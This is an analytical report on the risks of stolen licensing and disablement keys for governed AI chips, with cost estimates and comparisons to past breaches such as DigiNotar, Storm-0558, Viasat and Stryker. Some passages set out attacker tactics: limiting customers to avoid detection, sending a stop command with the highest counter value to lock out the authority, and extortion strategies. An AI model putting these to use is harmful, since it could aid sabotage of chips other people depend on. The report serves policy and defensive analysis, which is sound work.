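In the 2024 design, a customer could get a stockpile of licences from the thief all at once. At 10¹⁵ clock cycles per licence, running a chip for 180 days takes 32 licences. Power cuts would shorten that time slightly, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. The thief also chooses how many clock cycles each licence allows. A licence with a huge allowance might run a chip for years, if the firmware accepted an allowance that large, but a thief who wants customers to return would keep the allowances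 small.

Once a customer has paid for a building, a power connection and networking equipment, the thief can raise the price of a licence almost to the point where the customer would give up. A customer halfway through training a model is in a particularly weak position and can hardly go to court. A government that stole the key might ask for something other than money, such as a copy of the model.

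In this situation a licensing key lets a thief stop chips, but only the chips of people who chose to rely on forged licences. These buyers can protect themselves by demanding a large stockpile of licences or the key itself, or by paying extra for an ungoverned chip. Sensible buyers would allow for the risk from the start and pay less for licences that somebody could cut off.

To serve 100,000 chips of the 2025 type, the thief would have to answer about 2,300 requests a second if each chip had a thousand blocks. The customers are also a risk to the thief, because one who is arrested might lead investigators to the service.

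### Enough computing for a frontier model

Some buyers may care less about rental value than about training one powerful model. Suppose each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of an H100's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours, worth $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run would last about 289 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. The owner of 10,000 chips could finish a little over 60% of it with a key that worked for 180 days.

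The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from a former US executive order that, as O'Gara and colleagues note, required developers to report any training run above it. A leading model can need less than that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

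With 100,000 unlocked chips, a thief could do the computation for a frontier training run in a month or less. The other requirements are harder to meet. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and a licensing key doesn't provide those algorithms. Developers also need computing power for experiments before the final run.

The chips also have to be in the same place, or at least on very fast connections, because training spreads one calculation across all of them. Much of the grey market is too scattered for this. According to Epoch AI, one Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. At the assumed speed, 300 chips would take 26 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 2,000 chips would take four years. But the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case, the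 largest alleged scheme, are equivalent to about 141,000 H100s and could finish the run in about three weeks if one buyer had them all in one network.

Most clusters of that size belong to lawful owners, so the buyer might instead be a developer that the authority had refused more licences after a failed safety test. That developer would already have the chips, the network and the algorithms, and would need only forged licences to continue. It would also have much more to lose than a smuggler if inspectors found out. Even so, a stolen licensing key would affect frontier AI most through this kind of buyer, which the formula leaves out because its chips aren't diverted.

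### How long the key keeps working

The 180 days in the example is an assumption, and the real figure depends largely on whether the manufacturer can replace the authority's public key. In Petrie's 2025 design the key is wired into the chip, so the 100,000 diverted chips could run for the full five years of service that Petrie assumes. At a constant $2 per chip-hour, they would produce computing worth $8.76 billion, though ageing chips would probably rent for less.

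The authority would have to keep using a key it knew someone else had, because if it stopped signing, the lawful chips would run out of licences while the thief kept licensing the diverted ones. Petrie accepts this inflexibility because if the manufacturer wrote the public key into each chip after production, someone could write the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose.

Replacing the key, as Petrie's 2024 design allows, protects every chip that installs the update. An updated chip rejects older firmware, so forged licences no longer work on it, even if someone later steals the chip.

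Even if the keys can be replaced, the thief can still unlock the diverted chips, because their holders would refuse the update. Replacing the keys does stop the thief's market from growing, apart from chips that missed the update. If the keys are wired in, the thief can also unlock any of the million lawful chips that someone steals or resells in later years.

Firmware that expired after three months would also expire on the diverted chips, so their holders would have to install the new public key or lose the use of the chips. In the hypothetical example, the theft would then be worth at most $432 million.

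Lawful owners would face the same deadline. If 1% of them missed it, for example because their data centres had no internet connection and nobody brought the update in by hand, 10,000 lawful chips would stop working. Even owners who updated on time would need new licences immediately, because the new firmware would reject licences signed with the old key. The manufacturer could let the firmware accept both keys for a few weeks, but forged licences would then also work on updated chips during that time.

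Petrie suggests using a separate key for each batch of chips, which would reduce both problems. With ten equal batches, a thief with one key could unlock about 10,000 of the 100,000 diverted chips, worth $86.4 million over 180 days. If the authority then abandoned that key, it would put 100,000 lawful chips at risk of stopping instead of a million.

### Why the theft may stay unnoticed

The authority's own copy of the key still works after the theft, so only the people using forged licences see anything unusual, and they have good reason not to report it. In the 2024 design, their chips never need to connect to a network.

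Physical smuggling leaves invoices, customs records and missing servers. Even so, Epoch AI relied on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud to guess that investigators detect about a quarter of it. Investigators may well detect forged licences less often, because a thief can send one across a border as a small file.

The authority's best chance of detecting a stolen key is probably to get hold of a diverted chip that still works. If it has kept a complete list of the licences it signed, it can look up the number of the last one the chip accepted. If the number isn't on the list, somebody else is signing licences. Without a licence number to check, the authority couldn't be sure the key was stolen, because the holder might have broken the lock with laboratory equipment instead. Grey-market prices could also give a hint. Locked chips should sell for very little, so if they started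 to sell for nearly as much as ungoverned ones, somebody would presumably have found a way to unlock them.

A careful thief can make these clues rarer by having fewer customers. Suppose that unlocking all 100,000 diverted chips led to the thief's arrest after 30 days. By then, the chips would have produced $144 million worth of computing. If the thief unlocked only 10,000 and went unnoticed for two years, those chips would produce $350 million worth. A criminal who wants money quickly might still unlock them all, but a government would probably choose to unlock fewer.

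## What a thief gains from a stolen disablement key

A thief with a disablement key doesn't need any chips. The key works on chips that other people own, so its power grows with the number of lawful chips in service and with how many of them a stop command can reach. The loss is again a simple product:

loss = lawful chips reached × value per chip-hour × hours until the chips restart

In the invented example, the 1,000,000 lawful chips rent for $2 an hour each, so halting them all destroys $48 million of rental value a day. That is ten times the $4.8 million a day that forged licences could yield from the 100,000 diverted chips.

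But the thief doesn't receive the $48 million. Unlike forged licences, a halt provides no computing that anyone can use or sell. To gain from a halt, a thief must want the damage itself, profit from it indirectly, or find someone who will pay to avoid it.

### What a day without the chips costs

Rent understates the loss, because companies rent chips only if they expect to get more out of them than they pay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic, a large customer, was due to spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and that its revenue was approaching $45 billion a year by May. That is about $66 million a day in spending and $123 million a day in revenue. If all its chips stopped for a day and it never made up the sales, it would lose almost twice what the computing cost. At the same ratio, a day without the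 example's million chips would cost the companies renting them about $90 million in sales.

Their customers would suffer too. A hospital that relied on a cloud model to read scans would have to find staff to read them or make patients wait. Such losses are hard to price and depend on how long the halt lasts and whether users can switch to a model running on other chips. A bank with a second supplier might lose a few minutes. A developer partway through a training run would lose time but little finished work, since the run can resume from its last saved copy.

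The real stock of AI chips is much larger than a million. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 of the biggest sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of 44 million, which is probably too high because some of those sites were still under construction. If the stock had kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would have reached about 35 million by mid-2026.

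The table uses the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour for every row except the invented one.

| Chips halted | Rental value lost per hour | Rental value lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (invented example, at $2.00) | $2 million | $48 million |
| One large site, xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) | $0.8 million | $20 million |
| All the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025 (about 1.7 million) | $4.7 million | $112 million |
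| All AI chips running at the end of 2025 (about 16 million) | $44 million | $1.1 billion |
| All AI chips in mid-2026 (35 to 44 million) | $96 million to $121 million | $2.3 billion to $2.9 billion |

These figures are rough because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, an H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical peak speed, and rents don't follow that exactly. If each manufacturer had its own key, a thief who stole one key couldn't disable all these chips.

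A scheme that started with new chips would spread quickly, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. As long as new chips accepted the stolen key, the damage the thief could do would grow every month with no further effort.

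### Which chips a stop command reaches

A stop command works only if it reaches the chip. Petrie designed the 2025 off-switch around expiring licences because an off signal can't reliably reach chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise point out that authorities must know where chips are to shut them down. They consider it fairly straightforward to stop a dangerous AI system that runs only in data centres, but perhaps impossible once it has spread across personal computers.

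Diverted chips are especially hard to reach, because their holders hide them and can keep them offline. Lawful chips mostly sit in large, well-known data centres that have to be online because customers use them remotely. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

If a stop command in the invented example reaches 95% of lawful chips but only 5% of diverted ones, an authority trying to shut down the 100,000 diverted chips would stop 5,000 of them. A thief who used the same key against every chip would also stop 950,000 lawful chips, at a cost of $45.6 million a day. A disablement key meant for export control could therefore be much more useful to a thief than to the authority that lawfully holds it.

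Measures that help an authority disable chips also help a thief who has stolen its key. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracking chip shipments, concentrating AI computing in a few registered data centres, and having chips report their location. The resulting records would help an authority act quickly in an emergency, but a thief who stole them along with the key would have a list of targets. The one-way broadcast link that Dalrymple proposed for isolated data centres could also carry a forged stop command, if the chips accepted stop commands over it.

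The thief still needs a way to deliver the command. If chips accept commands only over a private line from the authority, the thief has to break into that line. If they accept a valid command from anywhere, delivery may be much easier. Because Forzani's circuit detects the command in memory traffic, a customer who rented such a chip and had the key might be able to stop it by writing the right 64 bytes to memory.

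Lawful owners could protect themselves by filtering out stop commands, but this would also block genuine ones, so the authority would presumably forbid it. After a first attack, many owners would probably filter them anyway, so a thief should expect a second attack to reach fewer chips.

### One sudden halt

A saboteur may need only one attack. The damage depends mainly on how the chips are restarted. If the authority can restart all million chips within six hours, the lost rental value is $12 million. If engineers have to spend three days visiting data centres to install firmware with a new key, the loss is $144 million.

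The worst case is a command that disables chips permanently. The grey-market broker known as Mike handled chips with a list price of about $37,500 each. At that price, replacing a million would cost $37.5 billion, more than the chips would earn in two years at $2 an hour each. The owners would also have to wait for replacements. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a million would take more than three months to supply.

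A sudden halt could also disturb the electricity grid. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If a million similar chips stopped together, demand could fall by up to about a gigawatt almost at once.

A stolen disablement key is probably most useful to a state preparing for a war or a crisis. The state could copy the key years in advance and wait to disable the chips until a halt would do the most harm. It loses almost nothing by waiting, whereas a stolen licensing key provides computing only while somebody uses it. The main risk of waiting is that the authority might replace its keys as a precaution, even without learning of the theft.

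A criminal could profit from a sudden halt without contacting the victims, by betting beforehand that the share prices of large cloud companies would fall. But the trades would leave records, and investigators would look for them.

### Stopping only a rival's chips

A thief might want to disable one company's chips and leave everyone else's running, which requires a way to target the command. If every chip holds the same secret and the command carries no address, the thief can choose targets only by choosing which networks to send the command through. If each chip has its own secret or ID, the thief also needs a list of the chips that company uses.

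Sales records wouldn't provide that list for the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the buyer of a chip is usually not its user. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so a key for one manufacturer's chips would leave the rest running. A site with a single tenant is an easier target. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day.

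A competitor would gain mainly from the rival's delay. A halt might also raise the rental price of unaffected chips. If rents rose by 10%, someone with a million of those chips could earn an extra $4.8 million a day at the example's price.

Slowing the chips may do more harm than stopping them, because a slowdown is harder to recognise and so can last longer. If the thief slowed the example's million chips by 20%, the lost computing would be worth $9.6 million a day. Over 100 days without discovery, the loss would reach $960 million, as much as from 20 days of complete shutdown.

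Investigators can also narrow down the suspects in a selective attack by asking who stood to gain. A company caught carrying out such an attack would risk prosecution and losing its customers, so a government seems a likelier culprit.

### Demanding a ransom

A thief could make money by disabling chips and extorting the victim. For this to work, the thief must prove that the key is real and be able to restart the chips once paid. The victim must also believe that the halt won't happen again, and the authority must be unable to restore service sooner.

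No governed chips exist yet to hold to ransom, so the best evidence comes from ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files, steal copies of them, or both, and demand payment. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The payments Chainalysis had traced came to about $820 million.

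*Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) has more recent figures from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. In Coveware's cases, which aren't a representative sample, 19% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 36% two years earlier.

The thief could easily prove possession of the key by announcing that a hundred particular chips would stop at noon, and then stopping them. This would cost the owner only $200 an hour, but it would warn the authority that someone else could issue valid commands. The authority could then start replacing the key, and the threat would lose value every day. The seller of a stolen licensing key can demonstrate it without this risk, because the buyer wants the key to work and will keep quiet.

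Restarting the chips is harder to arrange. A chip owner who paid for a restart could easily see whether it had worked, just as a ransomware victim can immediately test a decryption key. But if the command can only stop chips, the thief has no restart to sell. If the same key can also restart them, as in Forzani's toggle, the authority can use its own copy to restart them for free, so the owner would usually not need to pay the thief.

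A thief could get around this by shutting the authority out, such as by destroying its copies of the key or taking over the system that sends its commands. Both are much harder than copying a key. A thief might also exploit the counter that Forzani's circuit uses to reject old commands. If a chip accepted any number higher than the last one, the thief might send a stop command with the highest possible number, and the chip would then reject everything the authority sent. It would also reject the thief's restart command, so this would be much more useful to a saboteur than to an extortionist.

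The victim also has little reason to believe that a halt won't be repeated, because a thief can promise to delete the stolen key but can't prove that no copy remains. Victims of data theft have learned to distrust such promises. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that when police took down the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised victims it would delete. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial incentive to keep its word.

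A thief who means to keep the promise might still be unable to, as a case from June 2026 shows. A group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company, and reportedly received a ransom for deleting them. A second criminal group then turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names, and was threatening Klue's customers itself. In the same quarter, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything.

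Restoring service is the authority's equivalent of a backup. Coveware by Veeam notes that companies with good backups can restore encrypted files themselves, which is one reason criminals have moved towards stealing data. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) still puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. The million chips in the example would lose that much rental value in 51 minutes, so if restoring service took days, their owners would be under far more pressure than the usual ransomware victim.

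Coveware advises boards to ask whether payment would change the probability, timing or severity of future harm. For a threatened halt, the question about probability can become a formula:

highest sensible ransom = (chance of a halt without payment − chance of a halt after payment) × loss from the halt

Suppose a halt would last three days and cost the owners $144 million in rental value. If they thought paying the thief would cut the chance of a halt from 50% to 30%, they could sensibly pay up to $28.8 million in total. If the authority could restart the chips in six hours, the limit would fall to $2.4 million. If the owners thought payment made no difference, the limit would be zero.

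If a thief threatens everyone's chips at once, the owners would also have to agree on who pays the ransom, and each would prefer that someone else did. A thief who can target particular owners avoids this problem by making a separate demand of each.

The owners of AI chips are few and rich, and the low payment rates may be a poor guide to how they would behave. Coveware's average payment in the second quarter was $1.88 million, but the median was only $150,000. A few very large payments explain the gap, many from prominent law firms that feared their clients' secrets would be published. A single payment from a chip owner could make the theft worthwhile.

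The extortion threat is most credible while the authority is replacing the key. If that takes two weeks, an owner only has to trust the thief for that long, and might pay to be left alone. If nobody can replace the key, because the manufacturer wired its public half or a matching secret into the chips, the thief could demand payment every month. Regular payments would give the thief a reason to leave the chips alone, although people made much the same argument about LockBit's incentives, and anyone else with a copy of the key could demand payment too. Outside these two situations, extortion looks like a worse use of the key than sabotage, which doesn't require the victim to trust the thief.

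### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argued against such controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), calling built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It argued that good security uses several layers of protection so that no one flaw can shut down a system. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and industry rushed to remove them, and Nvidia saw no sense in deliberately adding a new one. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

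Nvidia cited the Clipper chip of 1993 as a historical example. The US government was to keep copies of the chip's encryption keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the back door undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also said its processors are already used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and traffic management, among other places.

Nvidia has a commercial interest, but its central point holds for a disablement key. Whoever steals one can stop other people's chips, most easily the lawful, connected ones. The list of uses overstates the immediate danger from a scheme limited to data-centre chips, like the one CNAS proposed. A hospital scanner with its own graphics processor would keep running, though a hospital that sent its scans to a cloud model could lose that service.

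The parking-brake argument doesn't work against default-off licences, which have no remote stop command for a thief to forge. A closer comparison is a car that needs a new code from the dealer every few days. Many drivers wouldn't want that car either, but a thief with the dealer's codes couldn't use them to stop it on the motorway.

Nvidia also objected to secret back doors and to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. If the authority publishes its rules, as Dalrymple proposed, and buyers know about the licence check, the control is not a secret back door. But publishing the rules doesn't mean buyers consent, and it doesn't protect the key. People objected to Clipper even though the US government had announced it publicly.

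A single theft of a disablement key from a central authority could harm a great many innocent users, as could a theft of Clipper's stored keys. But unlike Clipper's keys, neither a disablement key nor a licensing key exposes private data.

The reply is weaker on single points of failure. Petrie's thousands of security blocks protect against people who want to run a chip without permission, but for a lawful owner each block is one more part that could stop the chip. All the blocks of the main type also depend on the same authority. Petrie says the design must prevent anyone from using the blocks to obstruct legitimate work, and accepts that flaws in them could have that effect. Operators of isolated data centres may also worry that a spy might try to hide data in the 10 kilobytes or so of random numbers that the chips have to send out to get new licences.

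Default-off chips also stop if licences cease to arrive, whether or not anyone has stolen a key. Suppose the million lawful chips have six-day licences, with renewals spread evenly over time, and the authority suddenly can't issue any more. A sixth of the chips stop each day. After *t* days, up to the sixth, the total loss in rental value is $4 million × *t*². That is $4 million after one day and $36 million after three, compared with $144 million for a three-day halt by stop command. From the seventh day all the chips are idle, and the loss is $48 million a day.

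Spare licences would delay a shutdown. If every chip kept an unused six-day licence in memory, as Petrie's 2024 design allows, none would stop during the first six days without new licences. An attacker would have to keep the authority from signing or delivering licences throughout that time, while the authority and the owners looked for another way to get them through. A faulty software update at the authority could start the same countdown without an attacker.

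## What past thefts of similar keys show

Nobody has stolen a governance key for AI chips, because no authority holds one yet. The closest evidence comes from six break-ins elsewhere. In three, intruders got hold of a key or signing system that made other computers accept something they should have refused, and in the other three they gained the power to disable equipment other people were using. These cases roughly test whether a thief can exploit a permitting key quietly for a long time, and whether victims notice a disabling attack at once.

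### Keys that permit

A web browser checks that it has reached the real google.com in much the same way as a governed chip checks a licence. The site presents a certificate, a signed message that links its name to a public key, and the browser accepts it if the signature comes from a company on a built-in list. The Dutch firm DigiNotar was on that list. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its servers to create 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. One was for Google, and anyone who had it could pose as Google and read what users sent.

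The intruder may never have copied a private key, since control of the certificate servers was enough to obtain signatures. SecurityWeek reported that the intruder controlled all eight servers and altered the log files to hide it. An intruder could similarly obtain licences from an authority's hardware security module without extracting the key.

The break-in left traces from 17 June, and iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar revoked 128 false certificates by 21 July and 75 more by 27 July, according to CRN's *300,000 Iranian IP Addresses Compromised In DigiNotar SSL Hack*, but it missed the Google one. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for failing to tell its customers or the government promptly.

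Browsers can check with the company that signed a certificate whether it is still valid. From 4 August, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses checked the false Google certificate with DigiNotar, whose service reported it as valid until 29 August. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted that more than 99% of the addresses were in Iran.

Stopping the fraud also hurt people the intruder hadn't targeted. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its own online services, stopped trusting every certificate the company had issued, and so did browser makers. This made the genuine certificates useless too, and DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. An authority that abandoned a stolen licensing key before lawful owners had new licences would do similar damage.

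The theft of a Microsoft signing key is better documented, thanks to an official US investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a key Microsoft created in 2016. The group used it to sign login tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof of a user's identity. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software made it work for business and government mailboxes too. The group got into mail at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

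The earliest known use of the stolen key was on 15 May 2023. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. The key may have been in use for more than the 31 days before discovery, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft hadn't detected the intrusion. The State Department noticed because it paid extra for a detailed access log and had written its own alert for unusual entries. The alert had raised false alarms before, and staff could easily have dismissed this one.

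Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including that it had used a secret quantum computer. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had stolen it. It suspected the theft was connected to a break-in by the same group between April and August 2021, but had no specific evidence. If that is right, the group had the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

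Microsoft had intended to retire this key in March 2021, before that break-in began, but it postponed the change. Later that year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether because a manual replacement had been linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft thus left an old key in service partly to avoid cutting off lawful users, and an authority for AI chips would be tempted to do the same.

The 2022 breach at Nvidia is the closest case in subject matter, but the evidence is weaker, mostly trade-press reports, the intruders' own messages and a short company statement. Nvidia had fitted its 30-series graphics cards with a limiter, Lite Hash Rate, which slowed cryptocurrency mining so that more cards would go to gamers. In messages quoted by Sophos, a group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data and would leak hardware files unless the company agreed to "push an update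 for all 30 series firmware" that removed the limit. It later also demanded that Nvidia publish its drivers' source code by 4 March.

The leaked data included two certificates for signing Windows software. Dissent (2022), in *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates*, relayed security reporter Lawrence Abrams's account that criminals were soon using them to make malware look like Nvidia's own programs. An expiry date only prevents this kind of misuse if the device enforces it. One of the certificates had expired in 2014, but Cymulate, a security company, explained that Windows would still accept code signed with it under some conditions.

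Software signed with these certificates could pass Windows' signature checks, but the certificates probably couldn't be used to change a graphics card's firmware. If Lapsus$ had held the key for signing that firmware, it could have signed the update itself instead of demanding one. The group also claimed to be selling its own way around the limiter, but miners had already recovered 70% of the restricted speed without a stolen key, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*.

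### Powers that disable

Nvidia's comparison of a kill switch to a car dealer with a remote control has a real precedent. Texas Auto Center, an Austin dealership, sold cars to people with poor credit, who agreed to have a device under the dashboard that could sound the horn or block the ignition if they missed payments. In 2010, police accused a former employee of using a colleague's password to disable more than 100 of the cars. Owners had to call tow trucks and lost pay because they couldn't get to work. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010), an Associated Press report, covers the arrest and the charge but not the outcome of the case.

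The intruder first looked up particular customers, then found a database of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*. The password therefore gave him a list of targets as well as the power to stop their cars.

The Viasat attack was far larger and took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the network that managed customers' satellite modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to large numbers of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect.

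The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, so most of those affected were bystanders in other countries. The users in Ukraine included military and government agencies, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, and the EU said the attack had facilitated military action. Viasat stabilised the network within days. A factory reset could restore the modems, but many were in people's homes, where sending a replacement was often quicker. By 30 March, 34 days after the attack, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems and was still sending more.

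On 11 March 2026, attackers used the device-management software of Stryker, a US medical technology company, against the company itself. The software, Microsoft Intune, lets an administrator erase a lost or stolen laptop remotely. The intruders reportedly took over one administrator's account and created another with full powers, but Stryker has not confirmed this. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack in a warning about the misuse of legitimate management software and advised companies to require a second administrator's approval before wiping devices.

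The number of devices wiped is uncertain. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops. SOCRadar, a security company, cites a press report of nearly 80,000 devices wiped in three hours, while The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* gives more than 200,000, close to the attackers' claim. The counts may differ because Lobo's figure covers only laptops, while the others may include phones and servers.

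Ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that sales grew by 2.6% that quarter, compared with 10% to 12% in each quarter of 2025, and fell about $317 million short of analysts' forecasts. That shortfall is nearly $8,000 per wiped laptop on Lobo's count, several times the price of a typical office laptop. It is also less than five days of sales for Stryker, which sold $6 billion that quarter and expected to recover the shortfall later in the year. The loss therefore depended much more on what people were using the machines for, and whether they could do that work later, than on the value of the machines.

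The harm also spread beyond the company. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledged that some patients' procedures had been rescheduled because of shipping delays, although its medical products were unaffected. US prosecutors wrote that the disruption had in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland hospitals, where clinicians had to fall back on radio and verbal descriptions.

The Justice Department linked Handala, the group that claimed the attack, to Iran's intelligence ministry. The attack came less than two weeks after the United States and Iran went to war, and Handala called it retaliation. Like the Viasat attack, this one supports the view that a state at war would have the most use for a disablement key.

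None of these three attackers is known to have asked for money, but an engineer at Messer North America did. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that in 2023 the engineer locked the company's administrators out of its network and tried to extort $750,000, and was later sentenced to 32 months in prison. The lockout made the threat stronger, as locking out the authority would for a thief who had stolen chip keys.

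### How long the attacks lasted

The table sets out the six main cases.

| Case | What the intruder obtained | Who or what it affected | Time until discovery | Time from discovery to recovery | Who gained | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Control of signing servers, possibly keys | 531 false certificates; about 300,000 internet addresses | Over a month for the break-in; 50 days for the Google certificate | About six weeks to revoke the known false certificates; the company went bankrupt | Whoever was spying on users in Iran | Those users, DigiNotar and its lawful customers |
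| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | At least 31 days after first use; date of theft unknown | 9 days | Storm-0558 | People whose email it read, and Microsoft |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Two code-signing certificates and company files | Number of computers unknown | Unknown; the intruders publicised the theft | No clear end | Malware authors | Nvidia and victims of the malware |
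| Austin cars, 2010 | A colleague's password | Over 100 cars | Effect at once; cause within weeks | Not reported, but commands could reverse it | Nobody financially | Car owners and the dealership |
| Viasat, 2022 | Access to the management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Within hours | Days for the network; over a month for some customers | The Russian war effort | Customers and Viasat |
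| Stryker, 2026 | Reportedly an administrator's account | 40,000 laptops or more | The same day | Three to four weeks | Iran, as retaliation | Stryker, hospitals and patients |

For DigiNotar, the six weeks run from 21 July, when it had begun revoking certificates, to 1 September, when it revoked the last known false ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for the Dutch government, gives the September date.

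The DigiNotar and Microsoft cases fit the expected pattern for permitting keys, since the intruders used forged signatures for weeks while the victims' accounts seemed to work normally. The Nvidia case doesn't, because Lapsus$ wanted attention and gave the certificates away. Someone who objected to chip controls on principle might do the same with a licensing key. Publishing the key would alert the authority immediately and destroy the market for forged licences, but anyone with a diverted chip could then run the chip.

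People noticed all three disabling attacks quickly, but didn't always recognise them as attacks. The Austin dealership first blamed mechanical failure, according to ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. Owners of slowed AI chips could also mistake an attack for a hardware fault.

An intruder can also hide for a long time before disabling anything. Stryker at first said it had found no malware, but twelve days after the attack it corrected itself and said the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. In Albania, Iranian hackers had been inside government networks for more than a year before they knocked services offline in July 2022. These cases suggest that victims may not notice the theft of a disabling power until someone uses it.

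After discovery, Microsoft recovered faster than Viasat and Stryker. Once it knew about the forged tokens, it could reject them centrally, and the episode lasted 40 days from first known use to invalidation. Viasat and Stryker discovered the attacks on them almost at once but needed weeks to repair or replace equipment. Most of the time lost to a stolen permitting key may therefore come before discovery, while most of the time lost to a stolen disabling power may come afterwards. This contrast would be weaker for AI chips, because an authority cannot centrally reject forged licences on a chip that stays offline or has the old public key wired in.

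### Where the comparison breaks down

Only the Microsoft and Nvidia cases clearly involved stolen signing keys. In the three disabling cases, the intruders got into a system that could already send commands. The owner of such a system can close the stolen account and look up what the intruder did. In Austin, the immobiliser supplier changed all the passwords and gave the dealership a list of the commands it had to reverse, according to F&I Magazine's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage From Inside Invasion*. The records also helped police identify a suspect. A thief with a copied disablement key can sign commands on their own computer, where the authority can't close an account or check a log.

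The intruders in Austin and at Viasat and Stryker took over the system that delivers commands as well as the power to disable. Someone with only a copied disablement key would still have to find the chips and get a command to them. These cases therefore probably make attacks look easier to deliver, and easier to clean up, than they would be with a stolen key alone.

Wiping a device is also different from halting it. Stryker had to rebuild its laptops, and Viasat's modems had lost data they needed to work. A reversible stop command would leave nothing to rebuild, so the Austin cars are a better comparison. If the command disabled chips permanently, recovery would take longer than the weeks Viasat and Stryker needed.

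In the permitting cases, the DigiNotar and Microsoft intruders used forged signatures to get into other people's email, which a licensing theft would not allow. The State Department discovered the Microsoft theft by watching its own mailboxes. Forged licences would leave no such trace for a lawful owner to find, so the authority might take much longer than a month to notice. The Iranian users and American officials lost their privacy, which neither governance key should put at risk, so these cases are little help in estimating how much a licensing theft would harm the public.

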